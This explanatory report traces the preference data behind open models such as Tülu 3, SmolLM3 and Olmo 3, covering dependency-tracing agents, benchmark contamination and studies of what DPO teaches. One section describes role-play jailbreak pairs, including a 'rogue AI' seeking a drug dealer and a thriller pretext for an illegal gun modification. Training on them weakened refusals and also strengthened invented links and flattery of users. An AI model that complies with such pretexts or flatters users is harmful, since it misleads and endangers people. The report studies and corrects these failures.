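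The TruthfulQA column shows that coding pairs raised Llama's score by more than nine points, although nothing in them should teach a model about common misconceptions. The same pairs raised Qwen's score by less than half a point. This matters for the leaderboard disputes of 2023 and 2024, because a sudden jump on TruthfulQA is weak evidence that a model's developers trained on the test questions, unless a record of the data also supports that conclusion.

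UltraMix had the highest average on all eight models that Djuhera and colleagues tried, so its lead is unlikely to come from luck in a single run. But they revised the recipe after seeing results on the same tests, so some of that lead may not carry over to other tests. They also put mathematics at 17% of TuluDPO in the text but 5.3% in a table, so their account of its contents may be unreliable.

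UltraMix adds another step to the tracing because most of its pairs come from TuluDPO, which includes some pairs from UltraFeedback. It also adds a judge, FsfairX, and leaves out pairs on which FsfairX and GPT-4o disagree, so a model trained on UltraMix learns only preferences that both judges share.

### SmolLM3

SmolLM3 is a 3-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face released in July 2025. It can answer directly or write out its reasoning first, and Hugging Face used different preference data for each mode. According to its announcement, *SmolLM3* (2025), the pairs for direct answers came from the Tülu 3 preference dataset, and the team made new pairs for reasoning with two Alibaba models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B.

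Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, a longer account of the project, explains that no preference data with written-out reasoning existed at the time. The team therefore gave the Tülu 3 mixture's prompts to both Qwen3 models and always labelled the larger model's answer as chosen. This produced more than 250,000 pairs. If the team made one pair per prompt, that number fits the 8B mixture better than the 70B one.

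| Pairs | Prompts | Answers | What decided the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3's own | SFT data, WildChat and others | Pool of 22 models and Tülu 3 | GPT-4o's ratings |
| SmolLM3, direct answers | Tülu 3 mixture | Tülu 3 mixture | Labels in the Tülu 3 mixture |
| SmolLM3, reasoning | Tülu 3 mixture | Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B | The larger model always wins |

Nobody compared the two answers in a reasoning pair. If Qwen3-32B wrote that egg storage "depends on your fridge" and Qwen3-0.6B correctly answered "about a week", the vague answer still counted as the preferred one. Such cases are probably uncommon, because Qwen3-32B is more than fifty times the size of Qwen3-0.6B.

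Geng and Lambert's slides help explain why such a crude rule can work. They report an experiment on a model that solved 76.0% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems. SFT on answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 75.7%, lowered this to 70.3%. SFT on answers from a weaker 1-billion-parameter model, which scored 44.4%, lowered it to 46.4%. But DPO with the 3-billion model's answers as chosen and the 1-billion model's as rejected raised it to 81.5%. The model improved by learning from the difference between the answers of two models, even though neither scored higher than it did. The improvement depended on both sets of answers, so a record that named only the source of the chosen ones would be incomplete.

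The answers that Tülu 3 had written were on-policy when Ai2 trained on them, but off-policy when Hugging Face reused them for SmolLM3. Hugging Face also replaced Ai2's version of DPO with anchored preference optimization, a variant that it found more stable. The training run used 169,000 pairs, fewer than the 8B mixture alone contains, so Hugging Face must have left out many of the available pairs. How much of UltraFeedback reached SmolLM3 depends on which pairs it left out.

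Training had made the model worse at handling long texts, so Hugging Face then averaged several preference-tuned checkpoints and merged the result with an earlier checkpoint that handled long texts better. The merge weighted the two at 90% and 10% respectively, which slightly diluted the preference tuning.

Hugging Face also filled in the European Commission's form for SmolLM3. The resulting *SmolLM3-3B Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lists the two Qwen3 models and a Hugging Face dataset called SmolTalk2, but not Tülu 3, UltraFeedback or GPT-4o. SmolTalk2 may well contain the Tülu 3 pairs, and the mixture is far too small for the form to require its name. The summary's link for Qwen3-0.6B wrongly leads to Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which turns text into lists of numbers and can't write answers. A reader who relied on the summary would learn that Qwen3 models had generated some of the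 data, but not that GPT-4o's ratings decided most or all of the Tülu 3 pairs.

### Evidence that falls short of a link

Tülu 3's preference data is prominent enough to be mentioned in connection with many models. In a lecture, Lambert lists Tülu 3 and UltraFeedback among the synthetic datasets that defined their eras. NVIDIA's manual for its training library has a page, *nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.tulu3*, that describes a ready-made loader for the preference pairs. The loader makes them as easy to choose as UltraFeedback is in TRL, but it doesn't show that any particular model used them.

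Experiments by outsiders are easily mistaken for evidence of how a released model was tuned. Djuhera and colleagues ran DPO with TuluDPO on the SFT version of Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, and its average score rose from 44.90 to 47.66. Their test doesn't show how the Apertus team tuned the version it released. They did the same with SmolLM3's SFT version, so at least two preference-tuned models start from that checkpoint and were trained on Tülu 3's pairs, but only Hugging Face's was also trained on the Qwen3 pairs.

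### Why so few of the judges are people

People wrote many of the prompts in the Tülu 3 mixture, but a language model judged the responses. Of the five datasets that Djuhera and colleagues compared, HelpSteer is the one known for human judgments, and it raised Llama's average score by only 0.35 points. The dataset is small, and tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge are a poor measure of whether people like a model's answers.

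Cost is one reason for the shortage. In his book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that getting the most out of human data takes repeated rounds of training, very detailed instructions for annotators and hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, often with a specialist company managing the collection. He also writes that, as of 2026, no open model has fully open human preference data published with its collection methods. The largest recent releases he names are in NVIDIA's HelpSteer series.

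Anthropic and Meta had each met part of this standard. Anthropic published its comparisons but not the models it trained on them, and Meta published Llama 2-Chat but not the comparisons it collected.

Using a model as the judge makes part of the record easier to publish. Lambert and colleagues print the instructions GPT-4o received for each of the four ratings, so anyone can read the rubric and, as long as OpenAI keeps that version of GPT-4o available, run it again on new answers. But OpenAI hasn't published the preference data that shaped GPT-4o's judgment, so a trace from SmolLM3 through Tülu 3 ends at GPT-4o.

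## Olmo 3: rebuilding the record with AI agents

In late 2025 Ai2 released Olmo 3, a family of open models, with their training data and code. Olmo 3's preference data takes prompts from UltraFeedback and Tülu 3 but pairs them with new answers, many of which no judge ever compared. The details are scattered across a long paper, the model and dataset cards, and the training scripts, and each model or dataset named there has its own documents. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, June 2026) presents ModSleuth, a system that collects the public documents of a model release, has AI agents read them, and builds a dependency graph.

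### From documents to links

ModSleuth runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It first gathers a release's papers, cards, code and announcements, along with the upstream pages they link to, and sorts them into batches by topic, such as one training stage. It uses only official sources to avoid repeating other people's guesses. That rule would be a drawback for hobbyists' models. For example, the surviving record of Marcoroni-7B-v3's preference data is a comment in a leaderboard discussion.

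The agents then copy every mention of a model or dataset exactly as written, with the passage around it. Because names are often vague, they decide which mentions refer to the same thing only after they have seen several documents. For example, a paper may refer to "Olmo 3 32B" while a script names an exact checkpoint. Treating these as identical would claim more than the paper does, but the agents would record one model as two if they treated them as unrelated.

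ModSleuth therefore stores names in what Adhikesaven and colleagues call an identity lattice, with whole families at the top, partly specified versions below them, and exact repositories at the bottom. Each entry is a set of known properties, such as family, size and training stage. ModSleuth attaches each link to the most specific entry the evidence supports. For UltraFeedback, the family name would be at the top and `HuggingFaceH4/ultrafeedback_binarized` at the bottom. Lambert's post on Tülu 2 doesn't specify a version of UltraFeedback, so it would support a link to the family only. A search for models trained on the Hugging Face repository would leave out Tülu 2, while a search for the whole family would find it.

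Once the names are settled, the agents reread each batch and record the links. For each link, they note the two items it connects, a plain-language description of how one shaped the other, a general label such as "generated by", and the supporting passages. The system rejects any link without a supporting passage. It groups links from the same step, so a single entry for a preference pair can include the model that wrote the chosen answer, the model that wrote the rejected one, and the judge. The `datasets` field on a model card cannot record any of these details.

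When two documents describe the same link, ModSleuth merges the records and keeps the more exact name. If the documents conflict, as the text and metadata of Zephyr's model card do about UltraFeedback, it flags the case for a separate audit. People decide the cases that the audit can't resolve.

The process then repeats for each upstream model or dataset. SmolLM3's card lists FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, among its pretraining data. FineMath's card describes a classifier that picked the pages, and according to the classifier's card, its developers trained it on ratings by Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Llama's ratings therefore influenced the choice of SmolLM3's training text, although SmolLM3's card doesn't name Llama as a source.

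Adhikesaven and colleagues call this a direct dependency. The term covers anything that affects a model's training or weights, including datasets, parent models, and models that write or filter data, as well as everything those depend on. Under this definition, GPT-4 is a direct dependency of every model trained on UltraFeedback's scores. A direct dependency can therefore be distant or weak, and the longest chain they found has eight steps. An indirect dependency influenced the developers' decisions without entering the training. The benchmarks that Ai2 used to choose Tülu 3's preference mixture would be an example. The graph leaves out ordinary citations and models that appear in a paper only for comparison.

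### Counting the links

Measuring how many dependencies ModSleuth misses would require a complete graph to compare it with, and none exists. Adhikesaven and colleagues tried to make small ones by hand, but after many hours on a single model they still had gaps. Instead, they counted the links each system found that passed a check. They used four well-documented releases: Olmo 3, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, Hugging Face's SmolLM3, and DR Tulu, which Ai2 helped build to answer research questions.

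| System | Olmo 3 | Nemotron 3 Super | DR Tulu | SmolLM3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 37 | 70 | 28 | 36 | 171 |
| Claude Code, one prompt | 91 | 78 | 37 | 69 | 275 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 87 | 75 | 44 | 77 | 283 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 59 | 156 | 46 | 53 | 314 |
| ModSleuth, links of the release itself | 182 | 237 | 42 | 23 | 484 |
| ModSleuth, links found while tracing the release | 305 | 613 | 44 | 98 | 1,060 |
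| ModSleuth, every link upstream of the release | 481 | 1,023 | 62 | 127 | 1,654 |

The fairest comparison is between ModSleuth's 1,060 links and the best rival's 314. The last row also includes links for a release that ModSleuth found while tracing something else, and its total counts shared links once. Claude Code with a single prompt found 275 links, so most of ModSleuth's lead comes from dividing up the work and doing much more of it, rather than from a better underlying model. The lead also depends on the release. ModSleuth did best on Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 Super, which have long data pipelines, and found two fewer links than GPT-5.5 Pro on DR Tulu.

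SmolLM3's reported graph depth describes the base model, before any preference tuning. That graph may therefore omit the Tülu 3 pairs that Hugging Face used, although ModSleuth could presumably find them if someone started it from the chat model.

### Claude checking Claude

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also did the checking. It read the evidence cited for each link, searched the web for further support, and labelled the link verified, refuted or unclear. Claude Opus 4.7 separately audited the widest count. The counts in the table include only verified links.

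Claude therefore both extracted ModSleuth's links and approved them. If one Claude model misreads a sentence about which model judged some answers, a second may well misread it the same way. Adhikesaven and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest checking with a different family of models. The set-up could also favour ModSleuth over the GPT systems, much as Zephyr may have benefited because GPT-4 both labelled UltraFeedback and judged AlpacaEval.

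A count of verified links also doesn't penalise errors. If the checker caught every false link, a system that proposed 1,000 correct links and 1,000 false ones would score the same as one that proposed only the correct ones. The full graph has 9,112 links, of which 1,654 are verified and upstream of the four releases. The other 7,458 concern things like sibling models and earlier generations, and aren't upstream of any of the releases. The graph therefore contains no refuted links upstream of the releases. Somebody probably removed them before counting, so the totals can't be used to work out how often ModSleuth is wrong.

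Even a correctly verified link shows only that an official source states or implies a use. For example, DR Tulu's training data includes material from Ai2's ScholarQA, a tool that answers questions from scientific papers. ScholarQA's code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default, and ModSleuth records a chain from that model to DR Tulu. The chain is plausible, but the default setting doesn't show which model was used to generate the data.

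Adhikesaven and colleagues describe the graph as a lower bound on the real dependencies, because it omits anything developers kept private or forgot to document. It is a lower bound only if nearly all the verified links are true. If 5% of the 1,654 were false, the graph would contain about 80 dependencies that don't exist. Comparisons between models are also risky. In the widest count, Nemotron 3 Super has eight times as many links as SmolLM3, but the gap partly reflects how much each company published.

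The graph is more convincing as evidence of where the records are. Of the 9,112 links, 30.5% have support only in papers, 23.5% only in code, and 7.3% only in Hugging Face cards. Another 33.1% have support in more than one kind of source. Someone who read only the cards would therefore find at most about 40% of the links, and counts based on card metadata alone would probably miss more. The Hub's model tree would add little, since just 28 of the 1,654 verified links connect a model to the one it was built from. By comparison, 350 come from operations on the training data, such as writing or filtering it, and other models did most of those.

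Adhikesaven and colleagues, who talked to some of the developers afterwards, report that even the developers hadn't known about several of the findings. Min also works at Ai2, which presumably made those conversations easier to arrange.

### Strong and weak answers in Olmo 3

Olmo 3 has two main chat versions. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, while Instruct answers straight away. Ai2's paper, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes a preference dataset for each: Dolci Think DPO, with 200,000 prompts, and Dolci Instruct DPO, with 259,922.

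For Think, Ai2 made the preference pairs the same way Hugging Face had for SmolLM3's reasoning mode, always marking Qwen3-32B's answer as better than Qwen3-0.6B's. This method, called delta learning, relies on the difference in quality between the two answers. Ai2 used it instead of UltraFeedback's method partly because UltraFeedback's needs a varied pool of models, and few open models wrote out their reasoning.

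The prompts came from Olmo 3's SFT data and from parts of an older Ai2 preference dataset. Ai2 cleaned the chosen answers, for example by removing those that mentioned other model developers. It left the rejected answers as they were, since a bad one may make the contrast more useful. Long reasoning takes a lot of compute to generate, so Ai2 first compared mixtures of prompts using short answers. It then generated full reasoning for the three best mixtures and kept the one that did best in its tests.

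UltraFeedback supplied 32,778 of Think's prompts, or 16%. The prompts came without UltraFeedback's answers or the scores GPT-4 gave them. A model card that listed UltraFeedback as a training dataset would be accurate, but many readers would assume that Think was also trained on GPT-4's preferences. ModSleuth's written description of each link can record this distinction.

Instruct's dataset contains three kinds of pairs:

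| Kind of pair | Who wrote the answers | How Ai2 chose the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Strong and weak | Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, reasoning off | The larger model always wins |
| GPT-judged | A pool that always includes weak models | A GPT judge rates the answers, and the worst one becomes the rejected answer |
| Multi-turn | GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, or the two Qwen3 models | The stronger model always wins |

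The second kind is a revised version of the method behind UltraFeedback and Tülu 3. Ai2 first replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and used newer models to write the answers, but this gave worse results than its older preference data. Ai2 suspected that nearly all the answers were now good, so they differed too little in quality. It therefore included answers from weaker models in each set, and picked the worst answer instead of a random lower-rated one.

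For the multi-turn pairs, Ai2 extended prompts from Tülu 3's preference data into conversations. The two versions of a conversation differ only in the last answer. There are 10,000 of these prompts, and another 22,303, or 9% of the total, come from UltraFeedback. The paper's table of prompts doesn't divide the rest between the other two kinds, so readers can't tell from it how much of Instruct's data a GPT model judged.

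Ai2 also noticed that both methods favoured long answers, because GPT judges tend to prefer them and large models tend to write them. It therefore limited the length difference between the two answers to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn parts of the data. If the chosen answer about boiled eggs had 180 tokens and the rejected one 40, the pair would be dropped. The limit lowered scores on some benchmarks, especially in mathematics, but Ai2's staff almost always preferred the shorter answers when they tried the models themselves. Their taste therefore also shaped Instruct's preferences, through the length limit rather than through labels.

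### What a fixed pair of models teaches

When the same model always wins, its habits win too. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how much a single habit can give away. Suppose the stronger model uses bullet points in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the weaker one in a share $p_r$. Someone who sees only whether each answer has bullet points, and guesses when there is no difference, can pick out the chosen answer with accuracy

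$$\text{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

With shares of 70% and 30%, the accuracy is 70%, even if the bullet points have nothing to do with quality. More data from the same two models doesn't help, because the new pairs have the same bias. With a pool of models and a judge, a model that often uses bullet points wins some pairs and loses others, so bullet points predict the label less well. They can still predict it if the better models in the pool tend to use them, just as better models often write long answers.

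Curci and colleagues also tested the method with prompts from the preference data for Olmo 2, the previous generation. They trained a small Olmo 2 model on the original answer pairs, which an LLM judge had ranked, and its average score on four benchmarks rose by 4.80 points. When they replaced the answers with new ones from a fixed pair of models, such as Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the average fell by 0.14 points across the model pairs they tried.

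The result doesn't carry over directly to Olmo 3, which is larger, started from different SFT data, and did improve when Ai2 trained it on such pairs. For Instruct, Ai2 also combined them with GPT-judged pairs, and its limit on length weakens one of the most obvious habits. But a tracer should still record the two models that wrote the answers as a separate source of preferences, because the pairs may have taught Olmo 3 to format its answers like Qwen3-32B even though no one decided that it should.

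### What the training scripts add

Adhikesaven and colleagues say that Olmo 3's code is more informative about its DPO data than its paper. They describe the paper as high-level and point to the training script for the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model. The script loads several datasets whose file names include both the models that wrote the pairs, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and processing steps such as removing duplicates, filtering by topic and shortening conversations.

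*Olmo 3* does name GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and both Qwen3 models in its section on preference data. The script adds the exact datasets for one particular model, which matters to anyone who wants to load the same pairs. Ai2 also tried different amounts of data and length limits before it settled on the final models, so the totals in the paper may not match what each model was trained on, and the script is better evidence of that.

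Ai2 also used Qwen3-32B as a judge in the reinforcement learning that followed DPO. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem but not advice on how to store eggs, so for general chat, Ai2 had Qwen3-32B, with reasoning off, score each answer between 0 and 1, sometimes against a reference answer. General chat prompts make up about 20% of the reinforcement learning data for Think and 29% for Instruct. According to Adhikesaven and colleagues, the scripts show that Ai2 used the same judge for prompts without a checkable answer in RL-Zero, a separate group of Olmo 3 models.

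Think was first trained with DPO to prefer Qwen3-32B's answers to those of a much weaker model. Qwen3-32B didn't judge these pairs, because the larger model's answer was automatically marked as preferred, but it later scored some of Think's own answers. If it gives higher scores to answers that resemble its own, both stages trained Think to answer more like Qwen3-32B. A search for shared preference datasets would miss the second stage, because the judge's scores are produced during training and don't have to be published as a dataset.

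### The reward model behind Nemotron 3 Super

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super also learned from a judge that another company's model helped to make. Adhikesaven and colleagues pieced together this chain from the Nemotron paper, the card for NVIDIA's reward model, called GenRM, and the card for the preference data:

```
Nemotron 3 Super
└─ GenRM                              reward model
   ├─ Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507   starting model
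   ├─ HelpSteer3                      preference data
   └─ arena-human-preference-140k     preference data (part)
```

HelpSteer3 is NVIDIA's own collection of human judgments. The other dataset comes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. NVIDIA used only the parts it could use commercially. Human preferences therefore shaped Nemotron 3 Super through a reward model, as the preferences of Anthropic's workers had shaped Llama 2-Chat.

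The chain traces GenRM's judgment to annotators and voters, whose choices are public, and to Qwen3, which had already learned what a good answer looks like before NVIDIA trained it further. Alibaba has published much less about how it made Qwen3 than Ai2 has about Olmo 3. The chain doesn't show how much of GenRM's judgment comes from each source. Someone could roughly estimate this by giving the starting Qwen3 model and GenRM the same pairs of answers and counting how often their verdicts differ.

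Reward models can pass on preferences even earlier in training. ModSleuth found that Hugging Face used ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3, to score or filter some of the SFT examples for SmolLM2, the predecessor of SmolLM3. ArmoRM's scores therefore influenced which answers SmolLM2 imitated before DPO, and someone tracing only the DPO data would miss this.

### Graphs that contain only datasets

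Two related projects at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory traced datasets instead of models. *OpenDataArena* (2025), by a team of the same name, ranks training datasets by how well models do after training on them, and includes a tool for exploring where the datasets came from. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) extended this tracing.

| | ModSleuth | *OpenDataArena* | Li and colleagues |
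|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 4 model releases | 70 datasets | 83 datasets |
| What the graph contains | 2,526 models and datasets | 411 datasets | 430 datasets |
| Links | 9,112 | 941 | 971 |

Li and colleagues use steps that resemble ModSleuth's. One agent reads a dataset's card and looks for related papers, code and blog posts. Others summarise these and list the datasets used to build it, each with a type of link, a level of confidence and the supporting text. A last agent matches informal names to Hub repositories and removes impossible links, such as a source released after the dataset that supposedly used it. People review the low-confidence links. The agents ran on GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 models, so comparing their results with ModSleuth's on the same datasets would partly check Claude's reading.

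Very little of this work covers preference data. *OpenDataArena* selected datasets for their suitability for SFT. Li and colleagues started from 83 collections of instructions, mathematics, code and science, and judging by their names, none is a preference dataset. Neither project reports what share of its full graph is preference data. Preference datasets can appear as ancestors when someone has reused their prompts or answers for SFT, but the agents only trace where datasets came from, so they wouldn't find a binarized copy of UltraFeedback unless one of the starting datasets drew on it.

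The graph does cover part of the origins of the preference datasets in earlier cases. One of the 83 is Tülu 3's SFT mixture, which has 18 direct sources and a chain of ancestors eight levels deep. Ai2 took many of the prompts for Tülu 3's preference pairs from that mixture, so the graph can help trace who wrote those prompts. It can't show that GPT-4o rated the answers, because it has no entries for models.

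The types of link are also too coarse for preference data. Li and colleagues distinguish five: rewriting questions, adding a stronger model's reasoning, generating new examples from old ones, combining sources, and including data unchanged. None describes turning scores into pairs. Hugging Face's and Argilla's versions of UltraFeedback would probably both count as data included unchanged, although their preferred answers differ for about half the prompts.

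### Inherited TruthfulQA questions

Once a graph shows that a dataset descends from a benchmark, someone still has to check how many of the test questions the dataset contains. Li and colleagues searched for exact matches and found 811 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions in `openbmb/UltraFeedback`. This fits Cui and colleagues' statement that they had included the whole test.

They could trace questions from other benchmarks further. They counted 4,406 questions in Omni-MATH, a test of difficult mathematics. One training dataset contained 79% of them and another contained 58%. Caco-1.3M, which draws on both datasets, contained 38%, although its makers had never added the benchmark directly. *OpenDataArena* also reports finding questions from Omni-MATH and LiveCodeBench, a coding test, in training data.

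For TruthfulQA, Li and colleagues list only the step from the benchmark to UltraFeedback, with no datasets downstream. But Hugging Face's binarized copy of UltraFeedback and Argilla's first version also contained the questions, as did Nectar, which isn't in the table of contaminated datasets. The leaderboard users who read dataset cards and compared notes in 2023 traced these questions further than the agents did, mainly because they were looking at preference data.

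A link to UltraFeedback doesn't prove that a model was trained on TruthfulQA questions, since the cleaned versions of UltraFeedback descend from it too. Olmo 3 has such a link because its data includes UltraFeedback prompts. Ai2 removed prompts that overlapped with its own tests, but *Olmo 3* doesn't list TruthfulQA among the tests for the chat models, so that step may not have removed any of its questions. They are probably absent anyway, since Ai2 had already used a cleaned version of UltraFeedback for Tülu 3. The Dolci data is public, so anyone could check by searching its prompts for the 817 TruthfulQA questions.

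## Testing whether a listed dataset changed the model

Ai2 published Olmo 3's preference pairs and the model from before and after DPO, so outsiders can measure how training on the pairs changed it. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, measured this in 2026. Other researchers have studied how much preference tuning changes a model's opinions, whether raters reward flattery, and how to divide credit among a dataset's sources.

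### What a test of effect needs

Testing whether a dataset changed a model requires the exact preference pairs, the model just before and just after preference tuning, and a measure of the behaviour. Suppose a model gives a long answer to a question about boiled eggs 40% of the time before DPO and 70% after. The DPO run raised the rate by 30 points, but finding out which property of the pairs was responsible requires altering them and training again. If a rerun on pairs with answers of equal length gives 45%, the difference in length accounts for about 25 of the 30 points. The rerun also requires the training code and settings, and preferably several repeats, because results vary between runs by chance.

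Ai2 (2026) gives a similar list of what Goodfire needed: the individual pairs, intermediate checkpoints, training recipes and evaluations. Few models on Hugging Face come with all of these, and most don't name a dataset. Zephyr is one of the better models to test because its pairs and SFT model are public, and Argilla's Notus is in effect a rerun with altered pairs. However, there is only one run of each.

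### How Goodfire predicts what DPO will teach

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, try to predict the effect of DPO from the preference pairs alone. They used Dolci, Ai2's data for Olmo 3, which includes about 260,000 such pairs. For the main experiments, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's SFT data to get the model before DPO. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features. Each feature tends to become active for one kind of content, such as recipes, apologies or bold text. Single features can be very narrow, so the researchers grouped those that tend to be active together.

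For every pair, they checked which features were active in each answer. A feature counts as +1 if active only in the chosen answer, −1 if active only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. The pair's score for a group of features is the average of these values. Suppose four features respond to food-safety warnings. If the long egg answer activates three of them and the short one activates one of those three, the score is 2 divided by 4, or 0.5.

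The chosen answers in a dataset may be longer in general, which would make all sorts of features look preferred. Bhalla and colleagues therefore compare pairs on one subject with all the others:

$$\Delta = \text{average score in the subject} - \text{average score elsewhere}$$

If the average score for warnings is 0.3 in pairs about cooking and 0.1 in other pairs, $\Delta$ is 0.2, which means the dataset favours warnings more strongly in cooking than elsewhere. The researchers sort pairs into subjects by the content of both answers, ignoring which one was preferred, so the sorting alone can't produce the result. They also split the data in half and keep only differences that have the same sign in both halves.

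After running DPO, the researchers gave prompts from Dolci to both the original and the trained model and measured how much each group of features had changed. The method's predictions fitted the actual changes with an R² of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 means no relationship. A second version of the method starts from a type of prompt and examines how the chosen answers to it differ. Its R² was lower, at 0.58, probably because many of the prompt types each make up only about 0.1% of the data.

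The 0.9 is impressive, but Goodfire tested on prompts from the same dataset and used the same features for both the prediction and the measurement, so it doesn't mean that Goodfire can predict 90% of what a user would notice. Comparing the result with a simple count of words and formatting in the chosen and rejected answers would help show how much the autoencoder adds.

### From a weaker refusal to particular pairs

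One prediction was that DPO on Dolci would make a model more willing to comply with unsafe requests, and tests with standard sets of harmful prompts confirmed it. Goodfire's summary of the work, *Predictive Data Debugging*, gives an example of the preference pairs responsible. The prompt casts the model as a rogue AI in a fictional world without ethics, where it has to find a dealer for a certain substance. The chosen answer plays along and the rejected one refuses. When a similar request used a thriller as a pretext for asking about an illegal gun modification, the model refused before DPO but tried to help afterward.

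A pair that favors compliance over refusal may not reflect anyone's preference for compliance. In the part of Olmo 3's data where the larger Qwen3 model's response is always chosen, a pair would favor compliance whenever the small model refused and the large one complied. A GPT judge that gave more weight to helpfulness than to caution could have produced the same label.

Bhalla and colleagues repeated the safety tests on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and DPO made all four refuse fewer harmful requests. They used Tülu 3's preference data for the largest model, so the problem isn't limited to Dolci. DPO also made the models refuse fewer harmless requests, which suggests that part of the change was a lower tendency to refuse requests in general.

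### What changed when Goodfire altered the training

The researchers then tried to keep the benefits of DPO without the loss of safety. They could filter out the pairs that taught compliance, or keep them and change the reward, a method called reward shaping:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

In this formula, $s(x,y)$ measures how strongly an answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. An answer that shows the behaviour therefore gets a lower reward, even when the dataset marks it as chosen.

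According to Goodfire, a model trained on the corrected data refused the thriller request again. Filtering can only prevent a model from learning something, but a large enough $\lambda$ can make it refuse harmful requests more often than it did before DPO. Across the four models, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently raised refusals of harmful requests without raising refusals of harmless ones. It also kept most of DPO's gains on general benchmarks.

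Narrower behaviours were harder to remove. The table shows four that DPO strengthened in Llama 3.1 8B, with the result of the best method for each.

| Behaviour | After the best intervention |
|---|---|
| Inventing web links in answers on sensitive topics | Clearly reduced, but still above the level before DPO |
| Praising users who ask nonsensical physics questions | Lower on average, but possibly by chance |
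| Writing a peculiar kind of fan fiction, in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish | Lower on average, but possibly by chance |
| Recognising which benchmark a question comes from | Lower on average, but possibly by chance |

In the fan fiction pairs, the chosen answer writes the scene in detail and the rejected one politely declines. Bhalla and colleagues removed such pairs with a text search, yet DPO still tended to strengthen the behaviour. They then found a much larger group of similar stories in the SFT data. The preference pairs were therefore one of at least two sources, and other pairs that reward fan fiction in general may have had the same effect. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* similarly reports that, for Gemini, removing SFT examples with an unwanted property often works surprisingly poorly. If a behaviour persists after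 some examples are removed, those examples may still have contributed to it, because other examples can produce the same behaviour.

Goodfire also planted a behaviour by putting goblins into the answers for 5% of the SFT prompts and into the chosen answers for 5% of the DPO prompts. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half its answers to unrelated benchmark questions. All four methods Goodfire tried substantially reduced these mentions. Because Goodfire had supplied separate goblin examples to define the target, the test is better evidence that the methods can remove a known trait than that they can discover an unknown one.

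### Opinions before and after preference tuning

DPO on Dolci clearly affected refusals, but Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Value Drifts* that preference tuning on the usual datasets barely changes the opinions a model expresses.

The researchers started from four base models, Llama 3 (3B and 8B parameters) and Qwen3 (4B and 8B). For SFT, they used either WildChat or Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers written mostly by an OpenAI model. They then tuned the resulting models on 60,908 pairs from either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, using PPO, DPO or SimPO. SimPO is similar to DPO but needs no reference model. For UltraFeedback, they used Argilla's version, which leaves out the TruthfulQA prompts.

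To measure the models' opinions, the researchers wrote 550 questions on 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty, based on prompts from people in 75 countries. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that an answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. The researchers checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with 92%. "Drift" is the change in the average probability of a stance between the start and end of a training stage.

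SFT had a fast and sometimes large effect. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of the 3-billion-parameter Llama's answers by 38 points, mostly within the first 9% of training. Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point but the supportive share by 15. These shifts fit the datasets, since 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Part of the early change may come from a base model learning to answer questions.

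The next table shows the effect of further tuning on UltraFeedback, in percentage points. The table has no model name, but the surrounding discussion is about the small Llama after SFT on WildChat.

| Topic | PPO: support / neutral | DPO: support / neutral | SimPO: support / neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 / −5 | +7 / −13 | +11 / −10 |
| Immigration | +11 / −10 | +2 / −12 | +18 / −17 |
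| Climate action | +20 / −18 | +1 / −10 | +27 / −24 |

Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, but that is hard to accept for the larger ones. SimPO raised support on immigration by 18 points, more than the 15 points they count as an effect of SFT on Alpaca. The neutral share also fell in all nine cases. In a sample of neutral answers in WildChat, 62% were refusals, so UltraFeedback may mainly have made the model refuse less, as Dolci did in Goodfire's tests. The model would then express opinions more often, but those opinions would not necessarily change.

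The researchers attribute the small changes to the chosen and rejected answers usually taking the same side. Suppose the prompt asks whether shops should stop selling eggs from caged hens. If both answers say yes and the longer one wins, DPO makes one supportive answer more likely and the other less likely. The model learns to prefer longer answers but learns little about which side to take. The researchers compared the stances of chosen and rejected answers in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF and found very little difference in most pairs.

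The researchers tested this explanation by having a large Qwen model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts from the two datasets. They trained one model with the supporting answers marked as chosen and another with the labels reversed. After DPO, support for abortion rose by 84 points in the first model, and opposition rose by 90 points in the second. On immigration, the increases were 53 and 46 points. DPO can therefore shift a model's opinions substantially when the chosen and rejected answers take opposing sides.

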